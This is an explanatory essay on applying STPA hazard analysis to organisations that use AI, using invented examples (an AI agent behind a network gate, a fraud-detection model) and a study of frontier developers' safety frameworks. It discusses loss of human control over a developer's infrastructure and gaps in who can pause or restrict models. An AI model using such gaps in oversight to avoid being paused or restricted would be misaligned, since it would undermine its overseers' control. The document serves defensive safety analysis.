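# Hazard analysis above the technical level: applying STPA to management, regulators and politics in organisations that use AI

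## How STPA looks for hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems in which software, machinery and people act on each other, such as aircraft and missile defences. The usual guide is the STPA Handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). People from Boeing, Ford, General Motors and the US Air Force commented on its drafts, which suggests where engineers use the method.

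Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that can break. An analyst who uses STPA looks at who or what controls the system, what these controllers can do to it, and what information they have about its state. A controller can be a thermostat or a pilot, but also a manager who approves the use of an AI model, a board that sets the budget for checking it, a regulator, or a parliament. The theory behind STPA allowed for all of these from the start. Most introductory examples concern machines, though, and it is easier to understand what changes at higher levels after seeing the method applied to a machine.

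### Accidents in which nothing failed

Engineers still widely use two of the older hazard analysis methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists the components of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces how the failure would affect the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the accident and works back through the events that could have produced it, joining them with ANDs and ORs. With both methods, engineers often also assign a probability to each failure and combine these into a figure for the whole system.

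Analysing a system's components separately works, according to Leveson and Thomas, if the components operate independently and act the same in isolation as they do inside the system. There must also be no feedback loops, and analysts must be able to study interactions two at a time. Failures must be random enough to have a probability. These assumptions were close enough to true for electromechanical machines, but they fit software poorly, because software doesn't wear out and will repeat the same wrong action whenever the same conditions recur.

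The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows the gap. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered false signals from these sensors. This was expected, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but the software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

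*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines a failure as a component not performing its intended function, as set by its requirements. By that definition, no part of the lander failed, because the legs behaved normally and the program did what its requirements said. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. An analyst who asks only how each part of the lander could break can check every part and still miss it.

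A fault tree could have contained the scenario, since the notation allows an analyst to write "leg noise counts as touchdown" in a box. But nothing in the notation prompts the analyst to write it. Leveson describes filling in the tree as the "magic" step, because the contents have to come out of the analyst's head. By her earlier account in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the results tend to be poor, and many fault trees have a box that reads "Software Fails", which explains nothing. The case for STPA is mostly that it is supposed to prompt people to ask questions they would otherwise think of only by luck.

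### Safety as a control problem

The same 2004 paper introduced STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. STPA is one of several procedures based on STAMP, which contains no procedure itself.

STPA starts from the idea that safety belongs to a whole system. Engineers call it an emergent property, one that appears only when the parts interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing the valve, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson calls statements about the safety of a valve on its own meaningless. A whole plant can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a chemical works may reliably turn out its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

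To keep an emergent property within bounds, somebody or something has to limit how the parts behave together. These limits are the safety constraints, and in STAMP an accident means that the controls did not enforce them. Broken parts are one of several reasons why control can be inadequate.

The basic unit of STPA is the control loop. A controller performs control actions on a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller also has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the process. In a thermostat, this is little more than the current temperature and the target. In a person, it is a mental model, which can be wrong even when every machine is working properly. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, wrongly thought the doors were shut when he ordered the ship to leave.

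Leveson takes four conditions for controlling anything from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out its state. These conditions make a decent checklist, and many accidents happen because the controller lacked one of them.

"Control" has a wide meaning here. An interlock that cuts the power when a door opens is a control, and so is a maintenance procedure, an insurance policy or a criminal law. Leveson also gives the manager of an oil refinery a process model, which should include the state of the safety equipment and staff training. The chief executive of the oil company needs a less detailed one that covers more sites.

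Control loops stack. Each level sets constraints on the level below and gets feedback from it. Leveson drew the stack for a regulated American industry, and the part of it that covers operation looks roughly like this:

| Level | What it sends down | What comes back up |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and state legislatures | Laws, including those that set up and fund regulators | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
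| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions, industry associations | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Incident and operations reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |
| Operators and automated controllers | Commands to the equipment | Sensor readings |

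A second stack alongside it covers development, since a system's designers and operators often work in different organisations. The two groups have to communicate so that operators know what conditions the designers assumed and designers learn how the system behaves in use.

The idea of levels comes from Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group began with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study the operators, then the people who arrange the operators' work, and then management. Finally, they had to bring in lawyers, because management's commitment to safety depended partly on what the law rewarded. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) arranged these levels in a hierarchy, from top to bottom: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, staff,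 the work itself, and the hazardous process.

His complaint was that each rung had its own academic discipline. Political scientists studied legislation, organisational sociologists studied companies and engineers studied equipment, and hardly anyone followed one particular hazard from top to bottom. Research on management had drifted furthest from the hazard, treating the running of a hospital and the running of a bank as much the same job. Rasmussen also pointed out that the rungs move at different speeds: technology changes faster than management structures do, and legislation lags further still. (He had an account, too, of how competitive pressure carries organisations towards the edge of safe practice, which is a subject of its own.)

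Leveson kept the hierarchy of levels but changed how it was modelled. Rasmussen's later version, with Inge Svedung, used control relations for the social and organisational levels, but modelled events as chains of cause and effect and took design work as a given. Leveson extended the control loop down into the machinery, added system development, and classified the ways a loop can go wrong. She wrote that the same general factors apply at every level, with the important proviso that their interpretation may differ between levels.

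### The four steps on a small example

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can start and run programs by itself, analyse customer records on one of its servers. A small program, the gate, sits between the server and the internet and can block all traffic in both directions. The gate should block traffic while customer records are on the server, and lift the block afterwards so that the server can fetch security updates. Another program, the scheduler, starts each analysis job and signals to the gate when the job starts and finishes.

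Step one settles what the analysis is for. The stakeholders name the losses, the outcomes they regard as unacceptable. Here outsiders get hold of customers' data (L-1), or the company loses the use of the server (L-2). From these the analyst derives hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, leads to a loss:

- H-1: The server can send data to the internet while it holds customer records [L-1].
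- H-2: The server runs for more than a week with a known security hole [L-1, L-2].

On most days H-1 would do no harm, because nothing on the server would try to send the records anywhere. It is still a hazard, because the definition does not depend on luck. The definition also covers only states that the company can do something about. The company cannot stop strangers from looking for security holes, for example, but it can decide how long a hole stays open. Leveson and Thomas advise having no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage and keeping component names out of them. "The gate crashes" is a possible cause, and an analyst who writes it down as the hazard limits the search to crashes from the start.

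Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the server must not be able to send data to the internet while it holds customer records. A further constraint is that if the first is violated, someone or something must detect this and cut the connection.

Step two is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what. The gate is the controller, and the process it controls is the server with the agent on it. The control action is "block". The gate's process model has one entry, whether customer records are on the server, and the scheduler's signals provide the feedback for it. An engineer sits above the gate in the structure, writes its rules and reads its log.

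An arrow in this drawing means that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn that it does not mean people obey the commands sent through it, because commands can get lost and people can ignore them, sometimes for good reasons. They also note that drawing the structure can make a flaw obvious. This drawing already shows one, because the gate has to act on where *records* are but its feedback is about *jobs*.

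In step three, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a stated context. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways, and the analyst checks each action for all four.

| Type | The "Block" action in the example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The gate does not block traffic while customer records are on the server [H-1] |
| Given and harmful | The gate starts a block while the server holds no records and is fetching an urgent security update [H-2] |
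| Too early, too late or out of order | The gate starts the block after the agent has begun to load records [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The gate lifts the block before the last copy of the records is gone [H-1], or keeps it on for weeks afterwards [H-2] |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. If the gate had separate "start block" and "end block" commands, the same problems would appear as an end command that came too early or too late.

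Each entry must include the real conditions in which the action happens, since "Block" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. "The gate lifts the block because its records show that the job is over" is a bad entry because it mixes the unsafe action with an explanation of it, and explanations come later. STPA is a worst-case method, so an entry stays even if an existing safeguard might prevent the harm, such as the engineer noticing the open connection and unplugging it. The analyst then rewrites each entry as a constraint on the controller, such as "The gate must not lift the block before the last copy of the records is gone."

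Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. They may well be right, but the list of contexts in which an action is unsafe can still be incomplete, because somebody has to think of them.

In step four, the analyst develops causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a good one could have no effect. The analyst looks for causes of unsafe actions in four general places: the controller may break down, its rules for deciding may be bad, another controller may give it a bad instruction, or its process model may be wrong.

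The block can end too soon even when the scheduler and the gate both work as specified. The scheduler sends "finished" when the agent's main program ends, and the gate lifts the block when it receives that signal. But if the agent has started a second program to compress its results, that program can still be running with a copy of the customer records open. The connection is then open while the gate's process model wrongly shows the records as gone. As with the Polar Lander, the signal means one thing and the controller uses it as a sign of another. Making the gate more reliable would not help. It needs feedback about the records themselves, such as a check for remaining copies before the block ends.

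A good action can also have no effect. For example, the gate blocks traffic at the right moment and for the right length of time, but the server has a second network line for backups that the gate does not control. An analyst who studies only the gate's decisions will miss this scenario, because those decisions are correct.

The mistake Leveson and Thomas see most often at this stage is merely listing factors, such as a delayed signal, lost power or a broken sensor. Such a list doesn't show how several ordinary circumstances combine, so the analysis becomes more or less an FMEA. The analyst may also need to revisit earlier steps, for example to add a hazard that nobody had listed until the backup line suggested it.

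STPA has two steps in older studies. Leveson (2011) numbered only the search for unsafe control actions and the search for their causes, and treated defining the losses, hazards and control structure as groundwork.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, for much less time and money. They also wrote the guide to STPA, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Both are reasons to want outside tests before fully accepting the claim.

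Everything in the example except the engineer at the top is a machine, but an analyst can also ask who approved the backup line and whether anyone told the engineer. Perhaps a manager approved it under deadline pressure. The company's board may get monthly figures on speed but none on data handling, and its regulator may learn of leaks only after they happen. STAMP treats each of these people and bodies as a controller with control actions, feedback and a process model. Leveson and Thomas end their basic tutorial by noting that its examples have all been technical, but that STPA can be used for any sociotechnical system, meaning any system that combines people and machines.

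STPA's underlying theory has always included management and government, but they are harder to analyse than software. The command "block" has a beginning, an end and one program that issues it. It is much less clear what a board's control actions are, when a new law comes "too late", or whose beliefs make up a parliament's process model. What happens when an analyst applies the same four steps to management and government?

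## Describing an organisation as a set of control loops

An analyst can get the control structure of a server and its gate from the design. A company has no comparable design, so the analyst has to work out who controls what from the organisation chart, some written policies and a good deal of habit. Much of the extra work in applying STPA to managers and boards comes at this step, before the search for unsafe decisions begins.

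### Who goes in the boxes

An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but it doesn't show feedback or hazards. An analyst draws a control structure for particular hazards and includes whoever can affect them, so it can look quite different from the chart. In the earlier example, an AI agent analyses customer records on a server behind a gate. The manager who approved the backup line may work in purchasing, and the organisation chart may connect her to the gate's engineer only through the chief executive. They belong side by side in the control structure because either of them can open a way out for the records. The control structure should also include an outside firm if it can change the server's network settings, but probably not the sales department.

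Leveson and Thomas call the control structure a functional model. Each box represents a role, and each arrow represents something people in that role can send. One person can therefore fill two boxes, and a department of forty people can fill one. They suggest starting with broad boxes, such as a single one for the "flight crew", and adding detail later.

The direction of the arrows is harder to decide. Control, in their account, means making purposeful decisions to reach a goal. It typically includes supervising whoever is below and is closely tied to authority. Getting someone to react is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but can't give it orders, so the declaration counts as feedback. By the same test, a manager who only sets a team's priorities controls the team, while an engineer who reports a data leak to the board does not control the board,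 however fast it reacts.

Often neither of two people has authority over the other, so the analyst puts them at the same height in the diagram and draws any communication between them as a sideways arrow. If both control the same process and there is no such arrow, each may assume that the other is checking. Shared control can also be useful, because several people can each stop a dangerous operation without asking anyone above them. Arrows can also skip levels, for example when a chief executive can order engineers to switch off an AI system without going through their manager.

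Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually do little harm. If the analyst mislabels a control action as feedback, the later search for causes will still cover what happens when it is late or missing. That seems right for a mislabelled arrow, but it doesn't help when the analyst has left a controller out of the diagram.

To fill in the boxes, the analyst goes back to the safety constraints and asks what each controller has to do so that, together, they keep the system within them. These are the controllers' responsibilities. Each one calls for certain control actions and certain knowledge, and the knowledge calls for feedback. Leveson and Thomas go through this for the brakes of an aircraft. For the people around the AI agent, the result might be:

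| Controller | Responsibility | What the controller has to know | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure manager | Refuse any network line that bypasses the gate | Which lines reach the server, and which of them the gate covers | An up-to-date list of lines, checked against the server itself |
| Head of data analysis | Stop the agent's jobs if records could leave the server | Whether the gate works, and what it doesn't cover | Reports from the engineer who reads the gate's log |
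| Board | Provide the staff and money to check the gate | Whether anyone checks it, and what they find | A regular report on data handling |

By the last row, a board that gets figures only on speed has a responsibility without the information to carry it out.

### Responsibility, authority and accountability

This is enough to describe the gate, but not people. For organisations, Leveson and Thomas add responsibility, authority and accountability to the control loop, and describe all three as standard requirements of management. *Information requirements for enterprise systems* (2012), a paper on modelling organisations, defines a responsibility as a duty, held by some agent, to achieve, maintain or avoid a given state, within the norms of the organisation and of society. Authority is then the power to take the control actions that the duty requires, and accountability means having to answer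 to somebody for the result.

Ideally, a controller has responsibility, authority and accountability. The interesting cases for an analyst are those where one of these is missing or incomplete. The infrastructure manager may have a duty to refuse unsafe network lines but no real authority to do so, because a sales director can overrule her. A committee may have the authority to approve AI systems but never be held accountable for an approval that turned out badly. In the company that Leveson and Thomas use as their example, managers are accountable for cost and schedule but hardly at all for getting the product right the first time, so quality is probably what suffers when a project runs late.

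### Five stages instead of four steps

Leveson and Thomas treat the analysis of an organisation as an engineering project whose product is the organisation. The project has five stages: understanding the problem, working out what culture would solve it, turning that culture into requirements, analysing the control structure, and redesigning that structure. Most of what an engineer would recognise as STPA happens in the fourth stage.

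Their worked example is a company whose complex products are late, over budget and not quite what its customers need. They chose it to show that STPA can deal with properties other than safety. The company is a composite, because the results from the real companies they have worked with are confidential.

Leveson and Thomas see understanding the problem as the most important difference between analysing an organisation and analysing a machine. For an aircraft or a nuclear power plant, people understand the goals and constraints fairly well, and the stakeholders only have to select the ones that apply to their product. An organisation usually exists already and is failing at something, so the analyst first has to find out why. Leveson and Thomas do this mostly by interviewing managers, engineers and, if possible, customers. They explain what they want to learn, promise anonymity, ask simple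 questions and let the interviewees guide the conversation.

The interviews also show where practice departs from the formal rules. An analyst who worked only from the example company's procedures would have drawn its own "gates" and its risk analysis as functioning controls. The gates are checkpoints that a project must pass before it moves to the next phase. Nearly everyone understands why they exist, but when the schedule is tight, project managers often skip them and assume that the next phase will cover whatever they left out. Risk analysis often goes to new engineers without the experience to do it well, and the measures they propose often get no funding.

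The same can easily happen with AI. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a committee to approve each new use of a language model. Because the mechanism exists, the analyst can draw the arrow from the policy. The analyst still has to find out what the committee did with the last ten requests and how many uses were never submitted to it.

Leveson and Thomas follow the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein in defining culture as the shared values and deep assumptions on which a group bases its decisions. They ask the interviewees what would have to change. Typical answers are that engineers should be able to say no to a customer, or that managers should stop punishing people who bring bad news. The analyst rewrites these answers as a short list of principles, which both the leadership and the engineers must then agree to.

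This stage has no counterpart in the analysis of a machine, and it mixes rules with factual claims. "Technical decisions should not depend on the schedule" is a rule that a company can choose to adopt. But one of the sample principles, that increasing quality and safety leads to lower costs and shorter schedules, is a factual claim. It may often be true, but if it is false for some expensive safeguard, a company that adopted the safeguard for this reason loses its reason to keep it.

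Each principle becomes a set of requirements that somebody can check. The principle of technical independence, for example, requires someone other than the project manager to decide whether a project has passed a gate. Someone senior to both must settle disputes between them, and engineers must be able to report technical risks without going through the project manager.

The analyst draws the organisation's current control structure and has people from the organisation check it. This can take several rounds, because each reviewer may know only part of the structure. Some flaws are visible immediately. In the sample structure, four controllers at the same level are supposed to coordinate projects among themselves, but none of them is assigned that job, and the company's president is unlikely to be the right person for it.

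To find less obvious weaknesses, the analyst traces each requirement to the controllers who ought to meet it. One row of the resulting table, slightly reworded, reads:

| Requirement | Controllers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical independence | Project management, programme management | Technical decisions depend on the programme, on business strategy and on the project manager |

The entries in the middle column are the reason for those in the last. The people who are supposed to protect technical decisions from schedule pressure also have to deliver on schedule.

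Leveson and Thomas would run the full search for unsafe control actions and their causes only on the parts where it helps. They mention risk management as a candidate, since most companies put effort into it and it may not be clear why it fails. Managers may have wrong beliefs about the risks, the culture may reward optimism, or somebody higher up may press for lower risk ratings on important projects. STPA identifies possible causes, but finding out which of them operate in a given company takes a separate study.

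Some redesigns are simple. If nobody supervises a contractor's safety work, the contractor's manager can start doing so. Technical independence is harder because it needs a new authority, new lines of communication and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Leveson and Thomas say the independent technical authority in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has been extremely effective for more than fifty years in preventing the accidents it covers. But a navy may find it easier to protect such an authority than a company does when its product team brings in the revenue.

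Leveson and Thomas also report that employees often already know the solutions but have no time to carry them out, that a shared drawing helps people discuss them, and that STPA finds risks much more effectively than brainstorming by experienced staff. These claims are plausible, especially the first, but they rest on Leveson and Thomas's own work with clients whose results they cannot publish.

### Where the organisation ends

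A hazard is a state of the system, so the analyst has to decide what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the system's designers have some control. This works less well for institutions than for machines, because what people can control depends on their role. A company's managers can change its approval process but not data protection law, which a parliament can change. Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024), in *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, ask whether the system in the case of AI is the state, the organisation, the user or the language model. They also leave open who the controller is and what its responsibilities are.

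A public employment service might use a program to recommend vacancies. If the analyst draws the boundary around the program, the harm is that some applicants see fewer suitable jobs. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) trace the possible consequences. Applicants ask caseworkers for explanations that the caseworkers may not be able to give. Some applicants complain and need a legal basis for doing so. Employers may reach fewer qualified people. The analyst will see the caseworkers' difficulty only if the boundary includes the whole service, and a missing legal remedy only if it includes the law.

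For companies that develop AI, the boundary also separates two different losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic company that develops frontier AI (the most capable models) and uses its own AI agents for programming and research. The paper draws the boundary around the company and concentrates on two of the six losses it lists: losing intellectual property or proprietary information, and losing human control over the company's own code and infrastructure.

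Suppose somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The theft is itself a loss for the developer, because someone else now has a valuable asset. It is closer to a hazard for society, since nobody outside the company has come to harm yet, but someone will if the wrong people use the model.

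The two analyses then produce different requirements. The developer can do a lot to prevent the theft but very little afterwards. Those who could still limit the damage, such as the police or the firms that rent out computing power, are outside the company, so its analysis will produce no requirements for them. The company may also protect the weights only as much as their value to the company justifies, although the harm to others could be far greater.

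Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's perspective appears to understate the stakes. They kept it because mixing the two levels would, in their view, have made the analysis too diffuse to yield requirements that anyone could act on. That is a reasonable choice for a study of one company, as long as nobody reads its list of losses as society's list. (Who gets to decide on society's list is a political dispute, and a later section on governments and the public takes it up.)

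### Reading safety frameworks as a design document

An outsider can't interview a developer's staff, but can read the safety frameworks that the large developers publish, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their models. Carlucci and colleagues examined how much of a control structure these frameworks describe. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA that they took from Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use STECA when a planned system exists only as a "concept of operations", a description of who will control what, with what authority and feedback. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the safety responsibilities are adequate, and whether the controllers coordinate.

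Developers do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer. They combined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the companies' reports on their models and two laws in force, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

The study had two passes. In the first, the researchers built the control structure from these sources alone. They marked each element as stated explicitly, implied or absent, and did not fill gaps with guesses. They made an exception for practices so common in the industry that a source's failure to mention them would not suggest they were absent. For these, they asked who was responsible for the practice. In the second pass, they compared the requirements from the first with outside evidence such as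 research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. When they could not tell from this evidence whether the developer meets a requirement, they listed the point as something developers should disclose.

The resulting model has 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. The researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. The sources are fairly detailed on technical safeguards, and much thinner on who sets policy and who coordinates. These six rows concern the upper levels:

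| Control action | Named controller | Stated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model can access | None | None |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and produce quarterly summaries | None | None |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it drops | None | None |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None | The incident itself |
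| Allow temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete | Executive safety officer | None |
| Decide on scaling, including whether to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment | Executive safety officer | None |

The first four are the control actions without a named executor. SB 53 requires the company as a whole to send the report to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. But to meet the 24-hour deadline, a particular person has to know that the job is theirs, even at a weekend.

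There is a similar gap above the technical safeguards. For four of these safeguards, including access control, the sources describe what enforces the policy but not who writes and updates it. In the AI agent example, this would be a gate without the engineer who sets its rules. Reviewers may then approve exceptions one by one while nobody examines their combined effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that the sources name someone who can widen deployment, the safety officer who may allow a model's use before the audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow it. Yet in the last row of their table above, the same officer can also restrict the scope of deployment. Both can be true if that row covers decisions made in advance and the missing power is the power to pause or restrict models already in use. On this reading, nobody has the named authority to pull back a model that people inside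 the company are already working with, which is a serious gap but a narrower one than having nobody who can restrict deployment at all.

The last column matters as much as the middle one. The safety officer has authority over two important decisions, but the sources specify no feedback for either. Audit reports or incident summaries would be obvious choices. The sources also give every employee a way to report worrying behaviour by an AI model, but the control-loop model includes no channel for telling the employee what came of the report.

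Carlucci and colleagues treat the absence of these things from the public record as a finding in its own right, but they do not claim that the companies lack them internally. Each control action may have an owner whom the company has not disclosed. That seems fair, since developers wrote their frameworks to explain their commitments and nobody would expect them to list every job description. A regulator or journalist, though, cannot tell whether a control action has an undisclosed owner or none at all.

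Because the generic developer combines several companies' documents, one company's disclosure can fill a gap that another left open. A real company's published structure may well have more gaps than the merged one. The researchers used a language model to help parse the merged document and check the findings against the sources, and they reviewed its output by hand. Other analysts might have drawn the rows differently, and a later section covers this question of reliability.

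### Bargaining, interpretation and the word "control"

This approach assumes that it makes sense to describe an organisation as layers of controllers. Many people who study organisations would object. Managers bargain with each other, interpret the same rule differently, and get things done through favours and alliances outside the chain of command. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), a paper on designing software for use between independent parties, takes the opposite view: "No central controller enforces constraints in a sociotechnical system." On this view, the parties hold such a system together through commitments that they make to each other and can change.

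In *The Safety Leadership Paradox*, Cowley and Denyer see a need for both discipline and hierarchy, which they find implicit in Leveson's work on system safety. They also see a need for people who can make sense of unexpected situations and improvise competently, which research on high-reliability organisations emphasises. They consider failure to manage the tension between these needs a major contributor to organisational accidents. A company that took a control structure as its ideal might train sense-making and improvisation out of its staff.

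Part of the objection does not apply to STPA, which does not require a central controller or assume obedience. Its diagrams can include sideways arrows and several people in charge of the same process. Leveson also knew the sociological work, and Leveson and Dulac (2009) compared their approach with two schools of sociology and wrote that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents.

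Her main defence is the broad sense of "control", in which Leveson and Thomas include culture, self-interest and incentives as well as laws and insurance. But almost anything that affects behaviour then counts as control, which makes the claim that organisations are control systems hard to dispute. The broad sense also fits badly with their own test for drawing arrows, which requires purposeful decisions and not just influence, because a culture does not make decisions.

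An analyst can reconcile the two senses by using the narrow one to decide who gets a box in the diagram, and the broad one to keep in mind what the people in those boxes can work with and what influences them. Suppose a board pays bonuses for meeting deadlines, and staff get into the habit of cutting corners as a result. The board is a controller, the bonus scheme is one of its control actions, and the habit is part of the explanation when something goes wrong.

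Bargaining is harder to describe as a control loop. Suppose the head of product wants the AI agent to have access to more customer records this month, and the head of security wants another round of checks first. Neither can give the other orders, so they agree on access now in exchange for two more security staff next quarter. An analyst using STPA can draw two controllers at the same level, notice if nobody above them has the job of settling disputes, and examine the approval as a control action. But the diagram has no natural place for the promise of two more staff. The analyst could write it beside the sideways arrow between the controllers, but nothing in the method prompts this. Leveson made much the same complaint about fault trees. An analyst who thought in terms of commitments would immediately ask who owes what to whom, and asking this about every sideways arrow would take little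 extra work.

Differences of interpretation are a more fundamental problem. STPA can represent a data scientist and a caseworker who understand the same program differently, since each controller has its own mental model. But the context of an unsafe control action has to be the true state of affairs. Whether customer records have been copied off a server is a matter of fact, but whether a vacancy was "suitable" for an unemployed engineer is partly a matter of negotiation between the applicant and the caseworker under the law. De Troya and colleagues argue, following the computer scientist Paul Dourish, that the context of such systems is contested and constantly changing, and that what counts as relevant depends on who defines it. If they are right, analysts sometimes take a side when they write down the "true" context.

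De Troya and colleagues draw on Leveson's account of safety and do not reject control structures, but they are concerned about what an abstraction leaves out. They build on Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists' habit of abstracting from social context can make technical remedies for unfairness ineffective or even dangerous. De Troya and colleagues extend this argument beyond the software to the way an organisation operates and the institutions around it. They call a simplified description that wrongly omits something important about the context a "misabstraction". They studied the tender documents for a recommender system for public employment services and found that misabstractions at one level led to problems at others.

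Control structures can contain the same mistake. The governance model by Carlucci and colleagues has fifteen controllers, including the safety officer and the employees who report concerns. It has no separate controller for the board, although the document they compiled mentions board-level oversight. When they then applied STPA to the same generic developer, they reduced the structure to three controllers: the AI agent, the software engineer, and a single box for "safety and security oversight". This kept the analysis manageable. But if the safety officer wants to stop a model and the executives above her do not, the diagram doesn't show the disagreement, because they are all in the same box. An analyst who wants to examine it has to draw those people separately, because the search for unsafe control actions covers only the actions in the diagram.

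## When a management decision counts as unsafe

The gate on the server had only one control action, "block", for the analyst to check in the third step of STPA. Managers and boards approve releases, set budgets and suspend systems as a normal part of their job. The analyst has to say when an approval or a suspension is unsafe, which is harder for a board than for a gate.

Leveson and Thomas write each entry in five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context, and the hazard it leads to. An entry for a hospital might read, "The executive committee approves the release of a diagnostic model before anyone has tested the final version [H-1]." Without the context, the entry would describe only a normal part of the committee's job.

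They also warn against recording a decision's result instead of its context. "The committee approves a model that misses tumours" is a bad entry because the members can't see that result when they vote. A constraint based on it would amount to "don't approve bad models", which the members presumably know already. A better entry would use a condition they can check before voting, such as whether anyone has tested the final version.

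In STPA, approving an untested version of a model is unsafe even if it turns out to work perfectly, and bad luck after a careful approval doesn't by itself make the approval unsafe. This matters more for managers than for machines, because people tend to judge managers by results.

### A constructed example: suspending a fraud model

In this constructed example, a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year. A model flags 10,000 of them, and investigators check those claimants for fraud. The flag is right in 6,000 cases (60%), so the investigators check 4,000 wrongly flagged people each year.

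The agency's board can suspend the model. To say when a suspension (or the lack of one) is unsafe, the analyst needs hazards. Suppose the stakeholders settle on two:

- H-1: Most of the people the agency checks for fraud have done nothing wrong.
- H-2: The agency pays claims without a working way to pick out fraudulent ones.

The four types then look like this:

| Type | The board's suspension of the model |
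|---|---|
| Not given | The board does not suspend the model while fewer than half of its flags are right [H-1] |
| Given and harmful | The board suspends the model while most of its flags are right and caseworkers have no other way to select claims [H-2] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The board suspends the model more than one quarter after the share of right flags fell below half [H-1], or before caseworkers can select claims by hand [H-2] |
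| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The board lifts the suspension while the model would still be wrong about most of the people it flags [H-1], or keeps it in place after a successful repair while nothing else selects claims [H-2] |

A suspension can also be too weak. The board might stop new flags but let investigators continue the checks that the bad flags triggered. Leveson and Thomas put such cases under "given", because the controller acted, but with too little force.

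Now suppose the share of correct flags falls to 40%, perhaps because people have started to fill in their claims differently. The model still produces 2,500 flags a quarter, but 1,500 of them are now wrong, up from 1,000. Each quarter the board delays therefore adds 500 wrongly flagged people to the number it had been willing to accept. If it waits three quarters, 4,500 people will be wrongly flagged, 1,500 more than it had been willing to accept.

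A suspension would spare all 1,500 people wrongly investigated each quarter, not just the extra 500. But the agency would also lose the 1,000 flags that are still correct, unless caseworkers found those claims another way. The analyst can record both hazards, but STPA has no method for weighing a wrongful investigation against a fraudulent claim paid, so somebody else has to decide how they compare.

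The word "late" also needs a number. In their example of aircraft brakes, Leveson and Thomas write that the brakes must come on within "TBD seconds" of touchdown and leave the number for later. Engineers can calculate it from the speed of the aircraft and the length of the runway. The board has no such physical quantities to work from, so its deadline depends on how many extra wrongly flagged people the agency will tolerate. A limit of 500 gives the board one quarter to act, while a limit of 250 gives it about six weeks, a deadline that a board meeting four times a year will often miss. With the lower limit, someone who works at the agency every day would need the authority to suspend the model, so the choice of limit can determine who should hold that authority.

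The limit of one half in H-1 is also a choice. The board may leave the model running at 51% right but not at 49%, although the difference is only 50 people a quarter. Any limit has this problem, but without one a board can always find a reason to wait for the next report.

The deadline runs from the day the accuracy fell, whether or not the board knew about it. If investigators need three months to find out whether a flag was right, the first quarter is over before anyone can measure the problem. (This is one of several reasons why a board might fail to suspend, which the next section covers.)

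### Budgets, targets and policies

A suspension is about as close as a board gets to a valve command, because it has a beginning, an end and a visible effect. Much of what boards do, such as setting budgets, targets and policies, is less direct. The four types of unsafe control action still apply, but the analyst has to do more work to make them fit.

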